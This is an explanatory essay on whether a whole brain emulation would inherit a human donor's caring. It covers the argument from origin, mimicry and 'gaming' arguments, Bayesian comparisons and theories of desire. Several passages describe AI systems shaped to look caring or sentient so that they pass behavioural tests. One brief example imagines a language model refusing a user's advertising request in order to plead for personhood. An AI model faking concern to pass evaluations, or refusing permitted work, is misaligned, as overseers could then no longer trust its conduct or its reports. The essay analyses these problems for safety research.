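# Copied Drives as Evidence That a Brain Emulation Cares

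## Brain emulation and the argument from origin

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a proposed technology that would run a particular person's brain as a computer program. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail and build a software model of its parts. If the model were faithful enough, it would think and act much as the person did.

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) took an interest in emulation because they want to know whether any powerful artificial mind would care what happens to human beings. The argument from origin gives an unusual reason to think an emulation would. Humans care about one another because of something in their brains, and an emulation would contain a copy of it. The argument infers that a system cares from the origin of its motives, so it would apply even to an emulation that had never passed a test of good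 behaviour.

### From a brain to a running model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, describes the usual picture of the procedure. Technicians freeze a brain or vitrify it (cool it into a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices and feed them through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software extracts a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then add a mathematical model of each type of neuron, and a very large computer runs the result. The slicing destroys the brain, so nobody can compare the copy with its living donor, the person whose brain it was.

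Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) hypothesize in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that gave the field its terms, that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces a thought or a wish. The engineers would need only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If the hypothesis is right, they could copy a woman's concern for her children without being able to say what such concern consists of.

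Sandberg and Bostrom also drew the distinction between simulation and emulation that the argument from origin depends on. A simulation reproduces only some of a system's properties, often just its outward results, while an emulation reproduces its internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail and behaves like the original because of them. The term comes from computing, where software that emulates an old games console reproduces the console's processor and memory. It can therefore run cartridges its programmers never saw, including their bugs. A remake of one game may look identical on screen but can't run any other game. Even the emulator omits some properties, since it tracks the stored information but not the voltages. Which properties an emulation must keep depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom note that copying an analogue video effect might require a detailed model of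 the electronics.

They give a formal version too. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f, and an output O that depends on the state by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

where I is the input. A second system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs whenever it gets the same inputs from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once one has matched the states of the two systems one to one. The extra condition excludes a system that gets the right outputs from a clever G while something quite different goes on inside. Brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow, so no copy would track its donor's thoughts for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard. If the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, then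 whatever the copy does is something the donor might have done.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) applies the distinction to a language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. Such a model can pick up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or find nothing. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

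Many of the "digital twins" now in the news are simulations rather than emulations. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The model may predict brain activity very well, but it will not copy anyone's circuits, because the scanners cannot resolve single neurons.

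Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the most advanced models of whole nervous systems, those of a worm and a fruit fly, reproduce particular behaviours or known circuit activity. The argument from origin therefore concerns a future system, and nobody can yet check it against an actual emulation.

### Knowing what people value, and caring about it

Two salesmen visit the same widow. Both notice that she is lonely, fears burglars, and badly wants to hear from her son. One goes home and telephones the son. The other sells her an alarm she does not need. They know the same things about what she values, and the second may well understand them better because he makes his living that way, but her situation does not move him.

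Caring, in this sense, means being moved by how things go for someone or something, so that it shapes what one attends to, feels and does. It comes in degrees and is directed at particular people or things, as when a man dotes on his daughter. Injury can also separate caring from knowing what matters to other people, as in patients who keep that knowledge but no longer care.

A capable AI system will know a great deal about what people value, because it needs that knowledge to predict them. Emulation is tempting because getting the system to care about those values is a separate and difficult job. Sandberg (2011), in *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a post to a futurist mailing list, divides that job into two steps. Designers must first predict that a given motivation is safe, even in situations they have not foreseen, and then implement it properly despite commercial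 pressure and the usual rate of programming errors. He calls the first step an "inverse ethics problem" because designers must start from a list of acceptable behaviours, which is bound to be incomplete, and work back to a motivation that produces all of them and no misbehaviour elsewhere. The builders of an emulation would skip this work by copying an existing motivation that people have long experience of living with.

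### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans care because of certain mechanisms in their brains.
2. A good enough emulation reproduces those mechanisms, in the state they were in when the donor's brain went under the microscope.
3. The same mechanism in the same state has the same effects, whether it runs in cells or in a computer.
4. So the emulation cares as its donor did.

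Premise 1, that brain mechanisms produce human caring, is an empirical claim about people as they are now. The main candidates are the drive circuits, which produce wants, aversions and social attachments. These circuits are largely in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the areas those two regions act on. Relevant evidence comes from animal experiments in which researchers switch particular cells on or off, and from brain injuries and drugs that change how much a person cares.

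Premise 2 is an engineering claim, and the evidence on it comes from attempts to model small nervous systems and from what neuroscientists can say about how exact a copy must be. If "good enough" means "good enough to reproduce the mechanisms of caring", the premise is true by definition and gives no information about any actual machine. It needs a standard that somebody could check independently, such as a list of what the scan must record. The obvious commercial standard, that the emulation can do the donor's job, looks too low, because an emulation might write the donor's reports well without missing the donor's children. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes in passing that inheriting human values might take higher fidelity than making an economically functional agent.

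Premise 3, that the same mechanism in the same state has the same effects, is mostly a philosophical question, and surveys of expert opinion give a rough idea of how contested it is. Caring involves feeling as well as steering attention and action, and whether a program could feel anything is disputed. If caring didn't involve feeling, the premise would follow almost directly from the definition of an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom use a separate term, "mind emulation", for a brain emulation detailed and correct enough to also produce the experiences of a mind.

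Premise 3 has a gap even for someone who has no doubt that machines can feel. A mechanism in a given state has the same effects only if it receives the same inputs. An emulation's body, hormones and social contact would come from software or a robot, and its life would soon stop resembling the donor's. The conclusion is therefore strongest when the program starts. *Superintelligence 14*, an earlier guide in the same series, describes emulations as likely to have human desires "at least at the start".

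Evidence for premise 1 can also weaken premise 2, because the more easily a small physical change can alter human caring, the more detail an emulation has to reproduce correctly. If a drug can change how much a person cares within the hour, that is good evidence for premise 1, since it ties caring to a mechanism in the brain. But it counts against premise 2, because the mechanism then includes chemistry, and most current connectomes carry little molecular information, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out.

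### Who has relied on it, and how heavily

The 2008 roadmap does not use the argument. Its reasons for pursuing emulation are scientific, economic, personal (backup copies of oneself) and philosophical. In June 2011, however, Sandberg told the mailing list that a future in which emulations came first looked more survivable than one in which designed AI came first. He described his message as a loose summary of two or three years of discussion at two research institutes. Part of his case was that emulations come with human-like motivations by default, and he called human motivation "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor". He was replying to Richard Loosemore, who had reached the opposite conclusion because he thought designers might control the motives of an AI they had built but could not control those of an unmodified upload at all.

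Sandberg's answer does not depend on emulations being kind. He expected them to improve slowly, so that no single one would dominate, and societies already have police, markets and other means of getting unreliable humans to work together. The argument from origin therefore has to show only that emulations would be human enough for those methods to work on them.

The best-known statement of the argument, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is cautious. Bostrom lists the inheritance of human motives as one of three "putative" advantages of emulation over other AI, but says it is far from guaranteed. Capturing a person's evaluative dispositions might require very high fidelity, and even capturing them perfectly might add little safety, given what people are like. He concludes that emulations would at least be more likely to have human-like motives than a machine that values only paperclips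 or the digits of pi. This "might or might not be reassuring", depending on one's view of human nature.

Bostrom's forecast of what would arrive first weakens the argument further. In his article of the same year, he thought it likely that a cruder form of emulation would come before the faithful kind and would produce a distorted, roughly human mind. He expected the research to lead even earlier to neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any particular brain. According to the book, such AI would not have human motivations by default. If he is right about the order, premise 2 is false for the first machines to appear.

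Later writers vary in how much of this caution they keep. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that follows Bostrom closely, says that emulations "could inherit human motives", but expresses doubt that those motives would last in such a strange environment. Daniel Eth, who compared emulation with neuromorphic AI and with AI built from scratch, favoured getting emulation first. Users of online forums often drop the qualifications and take premise 2 for granted, arguing that digital people would be more powerful than biological ones but would keep human values, and so would deserve as much trust as anyone.

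Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) present the claim in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* under the heading "Inheriting human values". They credit Bostrom with the reasoning that simulations derived from humans should have similar motivations and values, which is a stronger claim than he made. They acknowledge that emulations may also inherit aggression and a taste for power, and answer that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives. That is a fair standard for choosing between technologies, but a machine could meet it without caring very much about anyone.

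The passage also opens a chapter on "embodied digital twins", which learn to imitate recordings of brains and behaviour and need not replicate the circuits. Mineault and colleagues hope that an accurate twin would also pick up the relevant safety properties. It might, but premise 2 does not cover a system that copies outputs, so the case for such a twin would have to rest on its behaviour.

### The donor's faults

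If every premise holds, the emulation cares about the same people as its donor did, and to the same extent. If the donor loved her family, was indifferent to foreigners and enjoyed humiliating her subordinates, the copy will have the same feelings. The premises that imply it inherits her affection also imply it inherits her cruelty. Mineault and colleagues list some of the traits a straightforward copy would inherit: a readiness for war, systematic biases, and a preference for those who are closer in family, politics, gender or race.

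Choosing the donor carefully would help somewhat. Bostrom hopes that the builders would look for exceptional virtue, and Mineault and colleagues mention Gandhi as a possible choice. But a donor's good record comes from an ordinary human life, and Bostrom says it is hard to predict how someone will act in radically alien circumstances, with superhuman intelligence and a chance at world domination. Copying would also turn a flaw that a few colleagues could once work around into one shared by every member of a workforce. Sandberg allowed that huge numbers of copies of one individual would complicate his picture.

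Mineault and colleagues propose replicating the brain's beneficial properties and leaving out its known pitfalls. This may be sensible engineering, but it gives up most of the argument from origin. To remove cruelty and keep affection, engineers would have to know which circuits produce each, and whether affection would still work after they altered the circuits around it. Copying was supposed to make this understanding unnecessary. The donor's record would also be weaker evidence about the edited mind.

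## Why origin can be better evidence than behaviour

People usually judge whether someone cares by watching what they do. A man who sits up all night with a sick neighbour probably cares about her, because concern is the most likely reason he stayed. This infers a cause from its effect, which works only when other causes are unlikely. If the neighbour is rich and is rewriting her will that week, he may still care, but his staying up is much weaker evidence of it.

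The argument from origin runs from cause to effect, from the copied drive circuits to the caring they ought to produce. It can fail, chiefly if the copy is wrong where it matters, but a motive to look kind does not undermine it. Origin is therefore most useful for judging systems whose makers wanted them to give a good impression, because behaviour is least useful as evidence there.

### The mimicry argument

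In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) give the most detailed account of how such shaping spoils evidence. They argue that many species in the universe can presumably pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate, and that it would be inexplicable luck if humans were the only conscious ones. We should therefore presume that an alien visitor who greets us is conscious. We should not presume the same of a social robot built in a factory, even if it behaves just as cleverly, because of how it came to behave that way.

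Their definition of mimicry involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has an observable feature, S1, that normally indicates another feature, F. The mimic has a matching observable feature, S2. The match counts as mimicry if the mimic has S2 because of how receivers, who treat S1 as a sign of F, react to the likeness. For example, a monarch butterfly's wing pattern (S1) indicates that the butterfly is toxic (F). The viceroy butterfly has a similar pattern (S2) because predators that avoid monarchs then avoid viceroys too. Similarly, "hello" indicates an intention to greet when a person says it, and a toy plays the word because children hear it as a greeting.

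Much ordinary copying falls outside the definition. Someone who follows a friend's route across stepping stones to keep dry is imitating the friend, but nobody's reaction explains the route. A mimic need not fool anyone, and it may have F itself. The viceroy may be toxic to some predators, but it is still a mimic if its likeness to the monarch explains its wing pattern better than its toxicity does.

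With that definition in place the argument is short.

1. When something is a mimic, its having S2 is not normally enough to infer that it has F.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics. They have features that suggest consciousness, and the best explanation is that those features follow a human model for the sake of human receivers.
3. So nobody can infer that these systems are conscious from features that would indicate consciousness in a human.

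The argument depends mainly on step 1, which Schwitzgebel (2026) illustrates in *AI and Consciousness* with the example of a zoo. A visitor who sees a striped, horse-shaped animal can normally conclude that it is a zebra. But suppose she learns that the keepers only want something that looks enough like a zebra to please the public, and might paint a mule. She can then no longer use the stripes to tell a zebra from a mule, though the animal may still be a zebra. Similarly, the argument removes a reason to believe that F is present without giving any reason to believe that F is absent.

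The inference can be restored by direct evidence of F, such as a chemist could get by testing the viceroy for toxins. It can also be restored by showing that nothing could produce S2 without F, which depends heavily on how demanding the receiver is. A toy satisfies a small child, but Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that a creature under evolutionary pressure to act as if it had a long-term memory would most likely do so by having one. A system can also stop being a mimic if its makers train it to succeed at something instead of to resemble something. Schwitzgebel's example is AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players by 2016. Its makers first trained it to imitate human experts by predicting their moves, then had it play against itself and rewarded it for winning, whether or not its moves looked human.

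An emulation built from the bottom up is not a mimic by this definition, although it resembles a human being far more closely than any toy does. If certain circuits made the donor tender towards his son, and the engineers copied those circuits, then the circuits explain the tenderness in both cases, and the explanation doesn't involve a receiver. Schwitzgebel and Pober leave room for this when they allow that sufficiently similar interiors might make it plausible again to treat two systems alike.

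They also say that history matters as evidence, but take no position on whether it helps to make a mind what it is. The argument from origin needs only the evidential claim. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled a perfect duplicate of the emulation's computer and its program, premise 3 would imply that the duplicate cared just as much. But nobody who found it would have the donor's life as a reason to think so.

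### The gaming problem

In *What has feelings?* (republished by YFile, 2023), Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch reach a similar conclusion from the study of animals. Scientists who want to know whether a crab feels pain look for markers, such as whether it tends its wounds, whether it gives up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus only when the stimulus is severe enough, and whether it comes to prefer a place where it received a painkiller. No single marker is decisive, but a long and varied list makes pain the best explanation, because a crab does not know what humans find persuasive.

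An AI system trained on human writing does have access to that information. Andrews and Birch call it "gaming" when a non-sentient system uses human data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people of sentience, the capacity to feel. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. They imagine a language model that, when a user asks for advertising copy about a soldering iron, refuses and pleads to be recognised as a person. They note that even this would prove little, because their own essay, including the plea, would soon be in the training data. Bodily signs can also be mimicked. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. It registers pressure and maps it to an expression modelled on a typical human response, so it grimaces without being in pain.

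Andrews and Birch hold that a marker open to gaming offers no evidence, while Schwitzgebel and Pober say only that it is not normally enough. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since even a bad test may be slightly harder to pass for a system that lacks the trait. Andrews and Birch's definition of gaming also applies only to non-sentient systems, so strictly one would have to know that a system felt nothing before one could say that it was gaming. Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition of a mimic avoids this problem by leaving open whether F is present.

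Andrews and Birch make an explicit exception for a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain. They say that if the emulation showed the same pain markers as the original animal, that would be a good reason to take the possibility of pain seriously, and the change from carbon to silicon would not be an adequate reason to deny it precautions. The emulation's behaviour counts as evidence here because the emulation was copied from an animal's brain. In *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, a commentary on their case for studying animals first, Evers objects that they have not dealt sufficiently with the change of material. This objection bears on premise 3, the claim that the same mechanism has the same effects in cells and in a computer.

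### From consciousness to caring

Schwitzgebel and Pober write about consciousness, and Andrews and Birch write about sentience, so extending their arguments to caring needs a defence.

The mimicry argument extends easily to caring, because its structure puts hardly any limit on the trait F. F could be toxicity or membership of a flock of parrots. It only has to be a trait that observers infer from outward signs, in a setting where the signs are there because of how observers react to them. People faked concern long before there were computers, and a firm that sells a digital companion has at least as much reason to make it seem concerned about its users as to make it seem conscious.

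One objection to the extension is that caring is partly a matter of what one does. If a system notices people's troubles and acts to relieve them, asking whether it is only mimicking someone who cares might seem as pedantic as asking whether AlphaGo only appears to win.

The objection is right about a system that would act well in every possible situation. It would have the part of caring that consists in attention and action, whatever explained it, and only the feeling would remain in doubt. But no test covers every situation. The salesman who sold the widow an alarm might well have telephoned her son if her friends had been in the room. Pressure to please a receiver shapes conduct where the receiver is looking, and we want an AI that cares so that we can rely on it elsewhere, including in a future where it no longer needs anyone's approval. Mimicry blocks the inference from conduct that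 people have observed to conduct that they have not, and safety depends on that inference. On balance, the argument carries over to caring.

The argument about consciousness does not carry over to caring unchanged. Direct evidence should be easier to get for caring, because researchers can look for the circuits that make an animal look after its young and see what happens when they switch them off. There is no agreed theory of what to look for with consciousness. On the other hand, a clever alien is probably conscious, but we should not assume by default that a mind of unknown history cares. Many conscious people are indifferent to strangers, so it would be no great coincidence if an alien were indifferent to humans.

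### Descent and resemblance

Philosophers of biology have tried to say when a likeness between two creatures is good evidence of a shared inner cause. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Elliott Sober (2000) considers a person who knows that she winces because she is in pain, and who sees somebody else wince. The traditional worry is that her own case is a sample of one. Sober answers that the size of the sample is irrelevant. He compares the two people to two urns of coloured balls. A thousand green balls drawn from one urn are no guide to the other if their contents are independent, but a single draw is informative if someone filled both urns from the same sack.

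Among living things, ancestry can play the part of the sack. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both show some behaviour B, that a mental state M produces it in humans, and that a different mechanism, A, could have produced it instead. If both species inherited B from a common ancestor that already had it, M need have evolved only once. A theory on which humans use M and chimpanzees use A needs at least two changes. Biologists generally prefer the family tree with fewer changes, and Sober shows that probability theory supports them here under three assumptions. Having an ancestor with a trait must make it more likely that the descendant has it, no outcome may be certain, and lineages must evolve independently once they have split. Then

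Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A)

The inequality means that one's own M is more probable if the other creature has M too, so having M oneself is evidence that the other creature has it. The inequality does not determine how strong that evidence is. In a later talk, *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, Sober (2018) stresses that the presence of a trait in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it, but need not make it probable.

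The reasoning gives no support where two behaviours merely look alike. Biologists speak of "slave-making" in social insects, but it has no common origin with human slavery, so the reasoning gives no grounds to expect a common psychology. It also gives no support if the two creatures turn out to use different neural machinery for the behaviour. Sober tentatively extends the point to computers. Humans share no ancestors with computers and built them to produce certain behaviours, so he thinks there is arguably no reason to expect similar mechanisms inside.

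Although an emulation is a computer program, this reasoning applies to it as it does to biological relatives. Sober's argument requires a causal connection that makes the two parties' traits depend on each other. Descent is one example, and he also mentions students who resemble one another because they had the same teacher, and neighbours who catch the same influenza. A scan is a more direct connection, since the donor's brain is itself a cause of the emulation's starting state. It can carry far more detail about one particular brain than genes do, though it may not carry the right detail. The counterpart of Sober's assumption about inheritance is that the copy is more likely to care if the donor cared, and a scanner that missed the relevant chemistry could make that false.

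### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers help to compare the two kinds of evidence. Nobody has measured any of them.

Take a system that is as likely as not to care about people, and give it a test of caring. A system that cares passes 95 times in 100. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it cares once it has passed:

P(cares | pass) = P(pass | cares) × P(cares) / P(pass)

where P(pass) adds up the chances of a pass from both kinds of system. If the makers shaped the system to pass this test, then one that does not care will usually pass as well, say 90 times in 100. The result is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or 0.51. The test has moved the probability by about one percentage point. If nobody shaped the system for the test, and one that does not care passes only 10 times in 100, the result is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or 0.90. The system gave the same answers in both cases.

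For an emulation, the starting probability can come from its origin instead of from a coin toss:

P(cares) = f·c + (1 − f)·u

Here f is the chance that the copy is faithful where it matters for caring, c is the chance that the donor cares, and u is the chance that an unfaithful copy cares anyway. Suppose the donor has a long record of kindness, so c = 0.97, and suppose u = 0.2. If f = 0.6, the probability that the emulation cares is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.66. If f = 0.9, the probability is about 0.89.

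The formula also shows how much the donor's character affects the copy's chance of caring. With f = 0.6, the copy has a 0.68 chance of caring if its donor certainly cares, and a 0.08 chance if its donor certainly does not. The difference between these chances is f, so when f is zero, the donor's kindness is no reason to trust the emulation.

On these figures, origin alone is better evidence than the test the system was shaped to pass if f is above about 0.41. It is better evidence than the clean test only if f is above about 0.92, which would be hard for a scanner to achieve.

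Evidence from origin and behaviour can also be combined. Passing the clean test raises the probability that an emulation with f = 0.6 cares from 0.66 to 0.95, while passing the test its makers shaped it for raises it only to 0.67.

The 0.95 is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that an uncaring emulation would fail nine times in ten, like any other uncaring system. But a botched copy may have the donor's memories, manners and vocabulary intact and lack only the concern. It would know what a kind person says, and might say it out of habit. If such copies pass half the time, a pass raises the probability that the emulation cares from 0.66 to only 0.79. A useful test has to detect a copy that has kept everything about the donor except concern.

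### What the scan leaves open

All this assumes that nobody shaped the emulation's behaviour, which is unlikely in practice. Running the model requires values for how each cell responds to its inputs, and a scan of the wiring does not supply these directly. Engineers may infer some of them from a cell's shape or from extra chemical scans, but will have to find others by adjusting the model until it works.

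Charl Linssen and Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation devoted to brain emulation, take this problem seriously in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025). They assume for the sake of discussion that emulation will succeed, and ask how to make the many choices on the way, such as how many compartments to divide each neuron into and how long each step of simulated time should be. If the steps are too long, neurons can fire together when they should not. Finer detail requires more data and computing power, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding it.

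They propose to guide these choices with large batteries of tests. Some compare the network's activity with biological recordings: how often neurons fire, the intervals between spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal), how far the activity of different cells is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others resemble the tests a psychologist gives a person. The emulation might find its way through a maze, name the colour of the ink in which the word "red" appears, retell a story, or recall a private memory. The tests also cover social cognition and prosocial behaviour. The aim is to match the donor rather than to score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should be dyslexic.

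Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" of fidelity. Nobody knows which tests are indispensable, which overlap, or what score would be adequate, and the choice of tests depends partly on people's values. Linssen and Koene also expect a person's needs, desires and goals to change after the person leaves a biological body, so they suggest giving the first tests right after the upload, before such changes confuse the comparison.

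The mimicry argument is another reason why the tests are not sufficient. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how well the model's behaviour corresponds to the original person's, and they expect modellers to optimise for it within a budget. Suppose that the donor always dropped what she was doing when her sister telephoned, but the new emulation lets the phone ring. The engineers adjust the unfixed values until the emulation answers, and then until it answers warmly. Many settings may achieve this. In some, the circuits of attachment respond to the sister's voice as they did in the donor. In others, those circuits hardly respond at all, and the emulation answers because its adjusted habits of speech and politeness are enough to produce the right words. The emulation passes the test with either kind of setting, and the engineers stop at whichever one they reach first.

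An emulation tuned in this way is partly a mimic, with the donor as the model and the engineers as the receivers. Its wiring still comes from the donor, but some of its warmth is there because the engineers took warmth in the donor as a sign of love and kept adjusting the emulation until they saw it. In the calculation, a test they used for tuning counts as one the system was shaped to pass, so passing it raises the probability from 0.66 to 0.67.

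How much of a mimic an emulation becomes depends on how much freedom the engineers had to tune it. Tuning is normal in science and does little harm when there are few values to adjust and plenty of data to pin them down. Sober describes a statistical result by Hirotugu Akaike which shows that any estimate of how well a fitted model will predict new data must take into account how many adjustable parameters it has. This is because a flexible model can match the old data by accident. A whole-brain model with a free value for every synapse would have many trillions of parameters, while a few weeks of psychological testing might yield some thousands of scores. A match with the donor's behaviour would be impressive if the scan fixed nearly all of those values, but it might mean very little if the scan fixed only the wiring.

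### Tests kept out of the fitting

Statisticians check for overfitting by fitting a model to part of the data and seeing whether it predicts the rest. The same method can work for an emulation if the held-back tests are different enough from the ones used to tune it. Another twenty telephone calls from the sister would not be different enough, because a system tuned on the first twenty could handle them in the same way.

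The cleanest arrangement is to fit the emulation's individual cells and then test its behaviour. Engineers would set each type of neuron to respond as recordings from real neurons do, and would use behaviour towards the sister only to test the finished model. Nobody takes a likeness between the firing of two cells as a sign of affection, so fitting it creates no mimicry of affection. If the finished emulation then ran to the telephone, it would not be because engineers had fitted that behaviour.

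If the engineers can't avoid some tuning on behaviour, interfering with the mechanism would give better evidence. Suppose a drug that blocks one type of receptor is known to make people less willing to exert themselves for others. The engineers could weaken the matching receptors in the model and see whether the emulation made less effort for the sister, by about the right amount, while its memory and speech stayed the same. If its warmth came from adjusted habits of speech, there is no particular reason why weakening those receptors should affect it. Ideally, the donor would have taken the drug before the scan, since the scan destroys her brain, and her results would have been sealed until the model was complete.

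A simulated lesion works in the same way. Injury to a certain area of the brain leaves patients knowing what matters to others but no longer moved by it. The engineers would silence the corresponding part of the model, and the emulation should change as the patients did. The prediction will be rougher here because no one would injure a donor to get a baseline, so the emulation can only be compared with patients as a group. If the emulation can feel, the experiment might also harm it.

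Andrews and Birch see some promise in this type of evidence for animals. They mention that octopuses dramatically change their social behaviour when given MDMA (ecstasy), and they hope that comparing distant species will eventually yield markers that a machine cannot game. An emulation has an advantage over the octopus because the expected result is specific to a human brain and in part to one person's. But the donor may have read what the drug does, and the emulation would remember. It could then act out the expected effect without meaning to, as patients sometimes do with a placebo. So the engineers should not tell it which sessions involve the drug, and should include some in which they change nothing.

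Such tests can be run only if the emulation includes the receptors that the drug acts on. If it was built from wiring alone, the engineers would have to add the drug's effect by hand, which would decide the result in advance. If the emulation fails a test and the engineers adjust it until it passes, they have fitted it to that drug and will need a different one to test it again.

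## What caring is, and whether a copy could have it

Even if the emulation passes all of these tests, whether it cares about the sister depends on what caring is. By premise 3, a copied mechanism has the same effects as the original, and running to the telephone when she calls is clearly one of them. Feeling glad to hear her voice may or may not be another. If only living tissue can produce that gladness, a very accurate software copy could have everything except the feeling.

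Philosophers usually discuss caring under the heading of desire, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) also describes Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring itself. In her view, someone who cares about a person is motivated to promote that person's welfare for its own sake, tends to notice whatever affects it, and is disposed to feel good when the person does well and bad when the person does poorly. Caring also brings emotions such as fear when the person is in danger and relief when the danger passes. In most people these things occur together, so we rarely need to ask which matters most, but an emulation might have some of them without the others.

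### Three theories of desire

Timothy Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, describes three main views of what is essential to a desire: that it leads to action, that it involves pleasure, or that it lets a person learn from reward.

The action theory of desire is the most widely held. In Michael Smith's version, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The belief condition excludes tics, since a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not want to. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that such an account identifies desire "by function, not by the presence of any particular feeling". T. M. Scanlon describes a related sense of desire involving attention, in which the thought of the thing keeps coming back in a favourable light and one keeps noticing apparent reasons for it.

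To have desires of this kind, an emulation would have to meet three conditions, none of which requires a feeling. It would have to reproduce the causal route from the donor's beliefs about her sister to what she notices and does. That route would have to work even in situations that have never come up, because a disposition covers those too. The route would also have to start from the sister's welfare. An emulation that answers the telephone only because the engineers would otherwise delete it has an instrumental desire, a desire for a means to something else, and will stop answering when the threat ends.

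Schroeder defends the learning theory, which he set out in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). The brain's reward system releases dopamine, which strengthens whatever habits led to a good result. On Schroeder's theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive this learning. If the donor wants her sister to be well, news of the sister's recovery acts as a reward and makes the donor more likely to repeat whatever she did beforehand. Acting, enjoying and paying attention are normal effects of the desire, but a creature could have the desire without any of them.

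Schroeder's theory implies that someone could want sunny days while feeling nothing about them and doing nothing to bring them about, which critics find hard to accept. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, so science may discover its nature as it discovered that of water. Carolyn Morillo also starts from the neuroscience, but she identifies the release of dopamine with pleasure, and pleasure with desire. Some of the evidence is against her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through those systems.

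On the learning theory, a copy would need both the reward signal and the learning rules by which that signal changes the brain. A copy with frozen connections might behave like the donor for a few hours, but it would want nothing, because its representations would not be driving any learning. The theory otherwise applies readily to software, since programs have learned from reward for decades. AlphaGo, for example, improved at Go this way.

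The feeling theory requires more. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues that to want something is to feel, or at least be disposed to feel, pleasure when imagining it or displeasure when imagining its absence. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he finds turned off. The man doesn't want to hear anything, and turning on radios seems pointless even to him. Smithies concludes that the man is motivated to turn them on but does not want to, because he takes no pleasure in the thought of it. In the reverse case, Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers" are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who long for sunshine though they are incapable of any behaviour.

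The worry is that an emulation might pick up the telephone for the sister every time in the same pointless way as in the radio case.

The comparison is not quite fair, however. The man with the radios has one disposition that is connected to nothing else in his life, whereas the donor's concern for her sister is connected to much of what she does and feels. She makes plans around her sister, remembers her birthday, worries when she is late, and finds another way to reach her when the telephone is broken. A faithful copy would have all of these connections, and much of the pointlessness in Quinn's example may come from their absence rather than from the missing pleasure. Holistic theories of desire, which count a state as a desire if it has enough of the typical features, can therefore treat the emulation and the man with the radios differently.

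If Smithies is right, though, the emulation has to feel pleasure before it can want anything, and engineers have not agreed on what to copy to produce pleasure. He accepts that we can define desire by its causal role only if we can define pleasure that way too.

### Mandelbaum's argument

In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum (2022) uses the link between desire and feeling to argue, in five steps, that an upload might do nothing at all.

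1. A wiring map of the brain omits neuromodulators and hormones, which make a difference to a person's psychology.
2. On a biological theory of consciousness, feeling depends on the brain's particular machinery, so a software copy may feel nothing.
3. Desire and motivation seem to involve feeling.
4. So an upload may have no desires or motivation.
5. Without motivation it will not do anything on its own.

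He adds that it might not even have beliefs, since many philosophers think a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. Uploads would then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control.

The claim about wiring is the best supported. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, norepinephrine, histamine, many neuropeptides, and steroids from the adrenal and sex glands. It usually leaves out even the direct electrical connections between neurons. Mandelbaum notes that Joshua Morgan and Jeff Lichtman, neuroscientists who favour mapping the brain, concede that drugs can cause sleep, calm or excitement, probably without changing the connectome.

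The claim about consciousness depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and Mandelbaum compares three. On the higher-order theory, a state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so a copy could be conscious. The biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block has defended as a serious possibility, ties consciousness to neural hardware, and perhaps to the way brains convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

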